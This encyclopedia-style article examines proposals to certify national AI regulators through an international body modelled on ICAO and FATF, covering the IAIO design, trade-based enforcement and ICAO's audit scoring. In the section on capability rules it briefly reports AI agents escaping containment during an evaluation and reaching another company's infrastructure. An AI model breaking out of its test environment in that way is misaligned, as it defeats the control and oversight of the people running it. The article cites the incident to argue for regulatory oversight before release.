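# International certification of national AI regulators on the model of ICAO and FATF

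## What it means to certify a national AI regulator

International certification of national AI regulators is a proposal for an international organization that would audit how each state oversees artificial intelligence and certify the states that pass. The model comes largely from civil aviation, where such audits already have consequences. In early 2015, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, examined Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation and found serious gaps in how it licensed and supervised airlines. That March, Japan and South Korea barred Thai airlines from adding flights. Well-run carriers lost business along with the rest, even though the auditors had inspected only the regulator and none of the airlines.

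In the AI version, a national AI regulator takes the place of the aviation department. An international body would check whether a state has adequate rules for AI and an authority that applies them in practice, and would certify the states that pass. If a state failed or refused the audit, it would be uncertified, and other states would stop importing its AI products or stop selling it the specialised chips on which large AI models run. Certifying a state's regulatory regime, rather than a firm or a product, is usually called jurisdictional certification. In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to do this. As of early December 2026, neither the IAIO nor any similar body existed.

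Two existing organizations provide the model. ICAO, created by the Chicago Convention of 1944, maintains common standards for civil aviation in 19 technical annexes and, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, leaves national regulators to implement and enforce them. It also audits those regulators, but other governments decide whether to bar a country's airlines. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and organizes expert assessments of how well each country meets them. It publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks tend to be more cautious about business from them.

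Under both ICAO and FATF, most of the harm to a country from a poor result comes from outsiders who act on it. The AI proposals copy this feature, so their effect would depend largely on whether outsiders acted.

### Product, firm, laboratory, state

People in AI policy use "certify" and "audit" for at least four different activities, and much confusion about an international AI body comes from mixing them up.

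Certifying a product means examining and approving one thing, as an aviation regulator does with a new type of aircraft. The nearest equivalent for AI is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. The result covers that model and can quickly become outdated. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a risk rating should apply to the model as its developer will deploy it and be revisited after updates or safeguard failures.

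Inspecting a firm means checking how it behaves, such as whether an airline keeps honest maintenance records or an AI developer follows its own safety procedures. This category includes the proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. It also includes much of an older idea from OpenAI's leaders, which Regroup Playbook recounts, for an authority able to "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards". Such an authority would deal with developers directly, and national regulators might have little part in it.

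Accrediting a test laboratory establishes that it is competent and independent, but not whether any particular model would pass its tests. AI has little accreditation of this kind so far. Developers have begun to give independent evaluators access, and a growing assurance industry would like to audit models, but the globally recognised benchmark it wants to audit against does not yet exist. Dennis Yap, who runs the Singapore company AI Seer, told The Straits Times (*AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*) that Singapore could be the place "where the world goes to get AI checked". He was describing a trusted laboratory, which is very different from an authority that judges governments.

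Certifying a state means judging whether its government gets these other jobs done, either through its own staff or through people it supervises. The auditor would examine the law, the agency and the agency's record of using its powers, and would never need to run a model.

Certifying states rather than individual models is imprecise. A certified state can still let a dangerous model through, because a competent regulator sometimes misses things, and a careful developer in an uncertified state loses its customers over problems it cannot fix. The reasons for certifying states anyway are mostly practical. There are fewer than two hundred states, but a very large number of models, which change every few months. A national regulator can have the power to enter a company's offices, which an international body lacks. Governments that would never let foreign inspectors near their leading developers'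 models might tolerate questions about how their own agency works.

### Rules on compute, capabilities and uses

The importance of auditing a regulator depends on which rules it has to enforce. Three kinds of rules recur in proposals for international AI agreements.

Compute rules limit the chips or the amount of computation that anyone may use for AI, for example by requiring a licence to train a model above a certain size. Capability rules impose duties that depend on what a model can do, such as the mandatory pre-deployment testing that a group of national leaders asked for in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) ("frontier" models are the most advanced ones). Use rules ban or restrict particular applications, such as social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behaviour. The organisers of a 2025 campaign for international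 "red lines" on AI listed bans on social scoring and on handing nuclear launch authority to AI systems, though CoinGeek noted that they offered these as illustrations and endorsed no specific line.

Outsiders can partly check whether compute rules are being followed without the regulator's help, because advanced chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of power. The check is only partial because owners can smuggle chips or rent them out, and counting chips does not show what they computed.

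Nothing comparable exists for capabilities. To find out what a model can do, someone has to run it, often with its safeguards switched off, and the developer controls that access. Someone then has to decide whether the result is acceptable and stop the release if it is not. Only a government with legal power over the developer can require all of this. Regroup Playbook claims more broadly that nuclear-style verification of AI is nearly impossible, because AI is software that people can copy, modify and share across borders. That seems too strong for compute, but it is close to right for capabilities, at least when the inspector has no access to the developer.

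A foreign auditor depends even more on the national regulator because AI systems can be dangerous before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update points out that this and the similar incidents that followed happened in testing, before the systems had any customers. A duty that begins on the day of release would have come too late. A regulator would have to know what goes on inside a developer for months before release, and a foreign auditor would learn of it mainly through that regulator's files.

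Rules on how AI is used are even harder to check from abroad, because the same model can summarise a school report or rank citizens by loyalty, depending on its operator's databases and instructions. Courts, labour inspectors or data-protection officers inside the country might discover violations. But the operator may be the state itself, as it would be with social scoring or nuclear launch, and the regulator then has to police its own government.

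A legal power can have effects that are not apparent from its text. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. No international body could have issued that order, but an auditor who had read only the legal text would not have guessed that it would cut off every user.

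The rules also differ in whether they are binding. According to Biometric Update's summary of Fusco's comparison of the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia, a US executive order set up a voluntary federal process, while Californian law and the EU's AI Act impose binding duties. A certifying body would have to decide whether a voluntary process counts as oversight, and whether a strict law in one state or province is enough to certify the whole country.

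### The calls for an international institution in 2026

None of the diplomatic initiatives of 2026 creates a body that certifies states. Several would set standards or encourage testing, and one or two might develop an audit function, but that would take further negotiation.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 17 September, shortly before that debate, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, Josephine Teo, wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that a UN treaty and an agency "akin to ICAO" could follow in time, with the United States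 and China taking the lead first. He said the comparison is weakened by the lack of agreement on how much priority AI safety should have, whereas nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety.

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call for control of frontier models. The 22 people who had signed it were the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported that Britain's prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Support has since grown to more than 30 countries, by Regroup Playbook's count.

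Some press reports made the statement sound firmer than it is. The headline of Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) is typical. In the version on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They do not say whether the institution would verify developers, data centres or governments, and only verifying governments would make it a certifying body. Støre compared it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material and facilities on site. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement establishes no UN agency, defines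 no thresholds and sets up no mandatory testing regime.

Singapore went further five days later, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He cited the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. Biometric Update notes that a convention would still leave open whether one jurisdiction would recognise another's evaluations, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. Jurisdictional certification is one possible answer to both questions. States would accept each other's evaluations because an auditor had vouched for the regulators behind them. The pressure to comply would come through trade, and national authorities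 would remain responsible for enforcement.

The phrase "ICAO for AI" has come to mean something that leaves much of this out. In Regroup Playbook's version, governments would repeat the bargain of 1944. The American and British delegations in Chicago fought over routes, fares and market access and never really settled them, but their technical subcommittees agreed on weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licensing. An AI agency would likewise work on common safety rules and on incident reporting that favours prevention over blame, while bilateral deals and smaller coalitions would handle export controls and access to compute. Such an agreement may well be easier to reach, but it would remove the penalties that certification relies on, since a state whose regulator failed certification would not lose chips or customers under the multilateral agreement itself.

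The United States already objects to much more modest international work on AI, and would presumably object more strongly to a body that graded governments. It voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, whom the General Assembly appointed by 117 votes to 2. The panel's job is to write an annual assessment of existing research, yet the American delegate called it an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). President Trump later told the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. A day after that, at the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against any drift "toward global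 governance".

France made its own attempt on 9 November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, and all but France had already signed the September call. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed and promised outside testing and shutdown mechanisms. Google, Meta and China did not sign, nor did the United States, although its Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The commitments concern models and firms,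 and no signatory agreed to an audit of its regulator.

Most recently, on 25 November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian-sponsored draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, citing the UN, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and its sponsors want developing countries to have wider access to the technology. The United States objected, as did the European Union, even though its Commission president had signed the September call. Supporting some kind of international AI institution evidently does not mean agreeing on what the UN should do or on whose terms.

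The full General Assembly takes up that draft in December. Separately, it holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December to build political support for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The Dialogue, the UN's open forum on the subject, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew representatives from 170 countries and more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). Both meetings are for discussion. Governments would have to open a separate negotiation to found an organization that audits governments, and as of early December they had not done so.

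## The International AI Organization proposal, step by step

If governments did open such a negotiation, they could start from the design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which describes how the International AI Organization (IAIO) could begin, what it would require of states, and what states would lose if they fell short. Most of the twelve authors came from universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. Writing shortly before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in late 2023, they wanted governments to settle the organization's structure within six months of a summit, a timetable that has long since lapsed. As a precedent, they noted that 52 governments had negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month.

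### From a founding group to a trade ban

Trager and colleagues assume that the states with leading AI industries already regulate their developers through licences and liability for harm. By late 2026 this was only partly true, because the American federal process was still voluntary. Under the proposal, the leading states' regulators then help other countries build similar agencies by sharing advice and lending experts.

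Next, a group of like-minded states founds the IAIO. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players might be enough to begin with. The full report calls for input from all UN members and treats the small group partly as a bargaining tool. If the wider talks stall, the group can go ahead alone, which gives other states a reason to agree.

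The IAIO then writes minimum standards together with national regulators. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set, under which every certified state would have to require three licences:

- A model licence, for developing and deploying any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations. The developer reports its training methods, data and hardware in advance. The developer or a third party evaluates the risks, and the regulator checks that the project really ran on the declared hardware and controls access to the finished model.
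- A firm licence, for companies that train models above a set amount of computation. It depends on their security and their record of compliance.
- A data-centre licence, for sites with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips. Operators must account for every such chip they buy, turn away unlicensed customers, and report those who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes.

Only the data-centre licence is mainly a compute rule. Computation triggers the model licence, but the regulator then has to judge what the model can do, so in practice this licence is a capability rule. An auditor could check a data centre's declared chips against the manufacturers' sales records, but would have little besides the regulator's own files for checking the risk evaluations.

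The trigger also goes out of date. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) estimate in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the cost of the compute needed to train a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that only just needed a licence in 2023 would cost about a thirtieth as much to train three years later. If part of that saving came from better algorithms, training would use less compute and the model would no longer need a licence. Trager and colleagues accept that someone would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

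Once the standards exist, the IAIO audits whether each state has written them into law and can reliably enforce them. The auditors would probably also ask whether the system achieves defined results, as FATF does. Trager and colleagues only outline the audit, but they suggest one source of evidence that doesn't pass through the regulator. The IAIO could track where AI chips are and who owns them, and use this to judge whether a state was keeping to the rules.

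A state without the staff to monitor its own firms could ask the IAIO to do it, while keeping the power to punish them. Trager and colleagues expect such states to be cheaper to certify. However, the IAIO would also be certifying its own work. The proposal puts certification and monitoring in separate branches, but one governing body would oversee both.

A state that achieves full compliance receives the certificate and keeps it as long as it stays compliant. ICAO, by contrast, publishes how far each state complies, and FATF names the countries with serious weaknesses. A single certificate is easy for a customs law to refer to, but it also makes a great deal of money depend on one yes-or-no decision.

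In the last step, participating states would admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified, and they could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues say certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving exports, because governments restrict chips for other reasons too. A state could therefore pass the audit and still not get the chips, which makes certification less attractive to the states that most want them.

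### Does enforcement become the default?

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two versions of the trade restrictions, "basic" and "strong". In the basic version, each participating state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states, as in aviation. Japan and South Korea acted against Thai airlines in 2015, although the ICAO audit did not oblige them to.

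The weakness of the basic version is free-riding. A government that bans an uncertified state's AI products must itself bear higher import prices and perhaps retaliation, while other countries share the gain in safety, so each government would prefer that others impose the ban.

In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. If the IAIO later withdraws another state's certificate, these restrictions apply without any new decision. A government that wanted to spare that state would have to change its own law, and would lose its own certificate by doing so, unless enough members agreed to change the standard for everybody. Trager and colleagues therefore say that the collective action problem is reversed, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcement. They present the strong version as an option that states might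 phase in after some lead time. The short summary goes further and lists a commitment to ban imports among the standards.

A simple comparison shows when the claim holds. Suppose a member would gain *g* by continuing to trade with an uncertified state. If it does so, there is a probability *p* that the other members will cut it off in turn, at a cost to it of *L*. Leaving aside its own interest in safety, it will enforce the ban if

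*p* × *L* > *g*.

Under the basic version, *p* is about zero because nobody punishes a state for continuing to trade. The strong version raises *p*, and the claim looks right for a small member that sells most of its AI services to other members, because its *L* is very large. But this depends on what members expect of each other. Each has a reason to enforce the rules if it expects the rest to do so, but if they all expect the rules to lapse, *p* returns to zero and the law makes little difference.

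The claim is much weaker for a large member. The US Congress could pass the required ban, but customs officers might never ask importers for proof, or officials might grant exemptions to friendly states that failed the audit. The United States would still comply on paper. Doing nothing would then leave the ban unenforced, so the default would have switched back. To restore enforcement, the IAIO's auditors would have to report the problem, its governing body would have to withdraw the American certificate, and all the other members would then have to stop buying American AI. Most of them would lose far more by doing that than by ignoring the violation.

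The automatic penalty may even make things worse here, because it makes the consequences of an honest audit more severe. The governing body could probably publish a bad finding about its largest member if the only result were embarrassment. But if the finding cut everyone off from that member's models, the other board members would look hard for a reason to renew the certificate. Smaller penalties that rise in stages would reduce this pressure, but would also deter less.

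Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow, and the strong agreement would fall back to the basic one "if it survived at all". Departures by a few large markets might be enough to cause this. Another danger is that a large member stays in but quietly neglects its own law, which seems likelier than leaving because neglect needs no announcement or vote.

As a precedent for the strong version, they say that requiring enforcement provisions in domestic law has worked well in some areas of shipping regulation. But when a port authority detains a ship, most of the cost falls on the ship's owner, whereas a ban on a widely used AI model would also hurt customers in the country that imposed it.

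Trager and colleagues also cite more general evidence from the record of the older regimes. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But aircraft became safer for many reasons besides audits of regulators, and Trager and colleagues concede that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to assess. Any safety gains from ICAO's audits came under something like the basic version.

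### A regime without a treaty

Harack lists "not requiring a treaty" among the proposal's advantages because the IAIO needs no legal authority over anyone. States would accept its audits because they want to trade, and enforcement would come through national laws. Trager and colleagues point to bodies that work without a founding treaty, such as the International Organization for Standardization and ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names. Neither body, however, asks governments to close their markets to one another.

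It seems right that the IAIO could be founded without a treaty, but it is less clear that it would last. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, explain that binding international law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences, while softer arrangements are quicker to reach and easier to revise. Without a treaty, a member could leave the IAIO by repealing a statute, and it could turn the auditors away without breaking any international obligation. Trager and colleagues cite research from 2022 as showing that agreements with enforcement tied to trade are the most likely to succeed, but that research was about treaties.

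The strong version would also face political hurdles to ratification, because every member's legislature would have to pass a law that cuts off trade with another country if an outside body finds against it. That body might not be intergovernmental, since Trager and colleagues also consider a private non-profit or a public-private partnership. They are reluctant to assume it would be a UN agency because the permanent members of the Security Council have divergent interests in AI, and some might use the audits to learn about their rivals' most advanced firms. To keep powerful states involved, they suggest copying the board of the IAEA, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but the powerful states would then help decide whether their own regulators pass.

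### What the auditors would not see

The proposal covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They chose this scope because private firms build most of the leading systems, civilian regulation looks achievable, and arms control is slow and often fails. By their figures, the American government spent about $3 billion on AI in 2022, while American firms spent $47 billion. They also expect civilian AI rules to have some effect on armed forces, which depend on civilian technology.

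The boundary between civilian and military AI is hard to maintain. By that definition, a model that a company builds for the general market and later sells to an army is civilian. Elsewhere, the same report bases the distinction on how people use the technology, which would make the army's copy military. A government could also remove a project from the audit by taking direct control of it. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, one of the best-known suggestions for an international red line, falls outside the IAIO's remit.

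Existing national laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, with the EU's AI Act as the clearest case. Rules in these fields are often unpublished, so an outsider who finds no rule cannot tell whether one exists. An IAIO auditor would have the same difficulty wherever a regulator said that another body was responsible for a system.

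Certifying states rather than firms is also meant to keep international auditors at a distance from civilian AI developers. A serious evaluation of a frontier model can require access to its internal workings and training methods. International inspectors with that access might leak trade secrets or pass them to their own governments, and Trager and colleagues note a belief that some states used the IAEA in this way. Under their design, only the national regulator sees the secrets, acting as a "firewall" between the developers and the IAIO. The regulator can also act faster than the IAEA, which has to refer violations to the Security Council.

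The firewall also keeps out evidence that the IAIO needs. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the IAIO would need to know in order to set its licensing threshold, but the developer and its government would have good reason to keep it secret. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's procedures for handling national intelligence, such as confidentiality agreements and private briefings for the director general. A state might also recommend a stricter standard without explaining why. Trager and colleagues admit that these measures probably won't fully solve the problem. The auditors would therefore know least about the countries with the most advanced developers, where a weak regulator could do the most harm.

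### Rival designs

In the same year, Ho and colleagues proposed a similar body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. Three people, including Trager, worked on both papers. This organization would also set standards and help states apply them. Ho and colleagues leave open whether it would monitor compliance, and describe options ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. The IAIO would audit national regulators, which falls in the middle of that range, and the rest of its design is built around those audits.

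Penalties have a smaller place in the plan by Ho and colleagues, who mention import bans only as something that states "might also adopt". They give more attention to rewards, such as access to advanced AI or computing power for states that take part. Rewards could influence countries that trade penalties cannot, since a state with no AI exports has little to fear from an import ban. Trager and colleagues also want the benefits of AI shared widely, but they would leave that to a separate organization.

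The name IAIO is older than the 2023 report. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had already suggested a very different International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would start as an informal forum hosted by a neutral country and issue only non-binding recommendations and standards. By 2020 they thought an existing initiative at the OECD or UNESCO might take on this role instead. They expected that strong oversight and enforcement would probably become indispensable in the long run, but saw no prospect of agreement on them while AI was so new.

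Their account of how international rules take hold contains an objection to trade penalties. They argue that when powerful states coerce weaker ones into adopting a rule, the change is at best symbolic and doesn't last. A government that wanted chips might pass an AI law and set up an agency to please the auditors, then give the agency nothing to do. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp, Schuett and colleagues, 2021), which reviews schemes for AI systems, individuals and organizations, describes a common failure in which certificates stand for practices nobody has adopted. The IAIO's check on enforcement is meant to catch this, but much would depend on how well auditors could tell whether a regulator was doing what its documents claimed.

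More recent proposals mostly take other approaches. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to certification. It proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonize and monitor domestic regimes, along with a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips, which would make chip access a reason to join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites that treaty as an example of an agreement whose inspectors could operate in every signatory state. These inspectors would depend less on national regulators than the IAIO does, but they could check hardware more easily than anything else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites the IAIO report, also recommends a treaty.

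*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems instead of states. Accredited private bodies would check each system against common standards, and regulators in different countries could rely on the result without judging one another. Companies would probably like this, because one certificate could replace several national checks. The scheme would do little about a developer whose government requires no certificate, particularly if the danger arises before the developer has a product to sell.

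States can be graded before an international organization exists. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorted national AI governance into tiers, using sources such as official agreements, court judgments and administrative decisions. For AI agents, a country with policy arrangements but no regulatory action could get no higher than tier B. The criteria for cross-border cooperation include whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement and whether its market-access rules cover foreign AI services. The grades are based on documents, without the interviews and site visits an auditor would want, and a low grade carries no trade penalty.

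## How ICAO audits a state's aviation regulator

ICAO sends auditors to interview officials on site under the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), a compulsory scheme that replaced a voluntary one in 1999. By the end of 2024 the auditors had covered 187 of the 193 member states, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. They had not reached Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and they had covered Afghanistan and Iraq using documents alone.

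### From questionnaire to follow-up visit

ICAO audited Guyana from 29 May to 11 June 2024, and the country scored 66.36%, according to INews Guyana's *Guyana achieves good rating for implementing ICAO standards*. Much of the work in such an audit happens before the team arrives and after it leaves.

Each state signs a memorandum that obliges it to keep ICAO informed. ICAO's *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results* describes the two main filings: a questionnaire about the state's aviation laws, organizations and operations, and a set of checklists for 18 of the 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention (the other covers security, which is audited separately). For each provision in the checklists, the state declares whether its rules are stricter than ICAO's, different in character, or less protective. It also assesses itself against the questions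 that the auditors will ask.

ICAO chooses which states to visit based on their earlier results, air traffic volume and progress in fixing known faults. States can ask to postpone, and they had ten activities postponed between 2022 and 2024. ICAO (2025) says many requests arrive too late for it to prepare an audit of another state instead. It now asks for at least 120 days' notice. If a state keeps postponing its audit, ICAO can send it a mandatory information request, and an incomplete answer can count against the state.

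On site, the team works through a standard list of "protocol questions". The edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. An auditor might ask whether the regulator plans its inspections of airlines, and then ask for the plan and the inspectors' reports. The state must show that it complies. If the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence, they record a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". The audit leaves out questions about activities that the country doesn't have, such as designing aircraft.

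The state then writes a corrective action plan, which sets out how and when it will deal with each finding. ICAO closes a finding only after the state has fixed every deficiency in it and ICAO has checked the evidence. Staff at headquarters can confirm that a missing regulation has been added by reading the new text, but a team normally has to go back to the state to confirm that inspectors have started doing their inspections. ICAO calls this return visit a coordinated validation mission. It carried out 15 of these missions and 16 off-site checks from 2022 to 2024.

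ICAO calls the arrangement continuous monitoring, but it mostly monitors paperwork continuously. It completed 36 full audits in those three years, and ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* (2025) records another 15 audits in 2025. At 12 to 15 audits a year, ICAO would take 13 to 16 years to visit every member once. The interval was six years under the system that ICAO began to phase out in 2011. Staffing is partly what limits the number of audits, as the roster has 114 qualified auditors and experts, many of them on loan from national governments. AI regulators would need much more frequent visits because models change so fast.

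### Eight functions and one percentage

The protocol questions test eight "critical elements", the functions that ICAO thinks every state needs to oversee aviation. ICAO's averages below draw on ten years of audit data for 159 states.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law that gives inspectors access and lets the authority enforce rules | 73.9% | 78.3% |
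| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with defined duties, money and enough staff | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and regular training for its experts | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Manuals, equipment and up-to-date information for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
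| 6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval | Checks on people and companies before they may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of those who hold a licence or approval | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of known problems, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Each percentage is a score for effective implementation (EI):

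EI = satisfactory protocol questions ÷ applicable protocol questions × 100

ICAO calculates EI for each element, each technical area (such as pilot licensing or accident investigation) and the state as a whole. Guyana's 66.36% means it satisfied the auditors on about two thirds of the questions that applied to it.

Every question counts equally, so a good overall score can hide the complete failure of one function. A state could have excellent laws, trained inspectors and a full programme of inspections, but nobody who makes airlines fix the dangerous faults that inspectors report. If all 790 questions applied to this state and it failed only the 52 on resolving safety issues, its overall score would be 738 ÷ 790, or 93.4%, far above the world average. ICAO also publishes a separate score for the last three elements, which cover what a regulator does rather than what it has, but the state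 would still get 87% on those 398 questions.

A single failure can be just as dangerous but would hardly affect the score. If the regulator lets one airline fly without meeting the minimum standards, the state may fail only one audit question, worth about an eighth of a percentage point. ICAO has a separate procedure for such cases, the "significant safety concern". ICAO defines this as a state letting a company keep using a licence or approval even though the company doesn't meet the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Auditors can raise one during an audit, a validation mission or an information request. ICAO then sends the technical details to all its members, and the state has to report regularly on its progress.

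ICAO words its public notice more cautiously. On its *Safety Audit Results* page, where anyone can look up a country's scores, it warns that a concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in an airline or an airport. Foreign governments learn that the regulator has not done its job, but must work out for themselves which of the country's airlines are dangerous.

Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO raised eleven of these concerns and five were resolved. At the end of 2024, nine were outstanding, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One of the nine dated from 2018.

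### What the scores show

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average had reached 69% in 2025. The average was 67.71% at the end of 2024, so the score that the headline about Guyana called a "good rating" was slightly below the average. Of the 187 audited states, 133 scored at least 60%, and ICAO counts 86 with 75% or more.

Since 2014, scores for the first five elements, which a state can largely satisfy by passing laws, hiring people and writing manuals, have risen by 9.6 points on average. Scores for the last three rose by 3.7 points, and the score for resolving safety issues rose by only 2. Progress on the first five is easier because a government can pass an aviation law in preparation for an audit, and the law remains in force afterwards. Making airlines correct their faults takes constant effort and can bring the regulator into conflict with a national carrier. Certification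 of AI regulators would depend heavily on their ability to resolve safety issues, which is still the weakest element in aviation after 25 years of audits.

Even the modest rise in the overall score may overstate the audits' effect. When ICAO returns to validate corrections, it re-examines only the questions that the state failed before, so the score can hardly go down. During the pandemic ICAO did more validations than audits, which it names as one cause of the rise in the world average from 66.71% to 68.17%. By the end of 2024, after full audits had resumed, the average had fallen by about half a percentage point. A new edition of the questions, which reduced their number from 943 to 790, may explain part of the fall.

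Repeat audits test everything again, so they better show whether states keep up their standards. Between 2014 and 2024, 50 of them produced a higher score than the previous audit, by 20.8 points on average, and 39 produced a lower one, by 15.3 points. ICAO takes the average net gain of almost 5 points as a sign that the programme works. But its figures for 2022 to 2024 alone show a small net loss, with 25 increases averaging 11.2 points and 17 decreases averaging 17 points. Some states evidently let their oversight decay between audits, sometimes badly, so a certificate that lasted until the next full audit would often be out of date.

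### Who closes the market

When ICAO raises a safety concern, it leaves its members to take "any actions that they may consider necessary". The best-known actions come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union, and they work differently.

The FAA has rated foreign regulators since 1992. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or carry passengers under an American airline's flight numbers. Its inspectors visit the regulator and check it against ICAO's standards, using the same eight critical elements but concentrating on licensing, flight operations and airworthiness. The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can continue their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they cannot add new ones, and American airlines may not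 put their flight numbers on those airlines' flights.

Thailand's failed audit in 2015 also led the FAA to downgrade the country from Category 1 to Category 2. In June 2015 ICAO published a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines, and the FAA's downgrade followed in December. The EU reviewed Thai airlines that same month and banned none, so the United States and the EU drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, after the Thai regulator had put its airlines through a new certification process. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than seven years later.

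The American downgrade also did Thailand limited harm, because Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles service a few weeks earlier. The main effect was to prevent the airline from resuming it. A country whose airlines did a lot of business in the United States would have had a stronger reason to regain its rating quickly. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and recovered it in September 2023, with technical help from the FAA.

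The EU Air Safety List, which dates from 2006, covers airlines that may not fly to the EU or may do so only with certain aircraft. The European Commission decides which airlines to list, on the advice of a committee of national aviation experts. The committee considers ICAO's audit results and the findings of European inspectors who examine foreign aircraft on the ground, and the airlines and regulators concerned can defend themselves. If the Commission concludes that a regulator cannot supervise its airlines, it can ban all of them.

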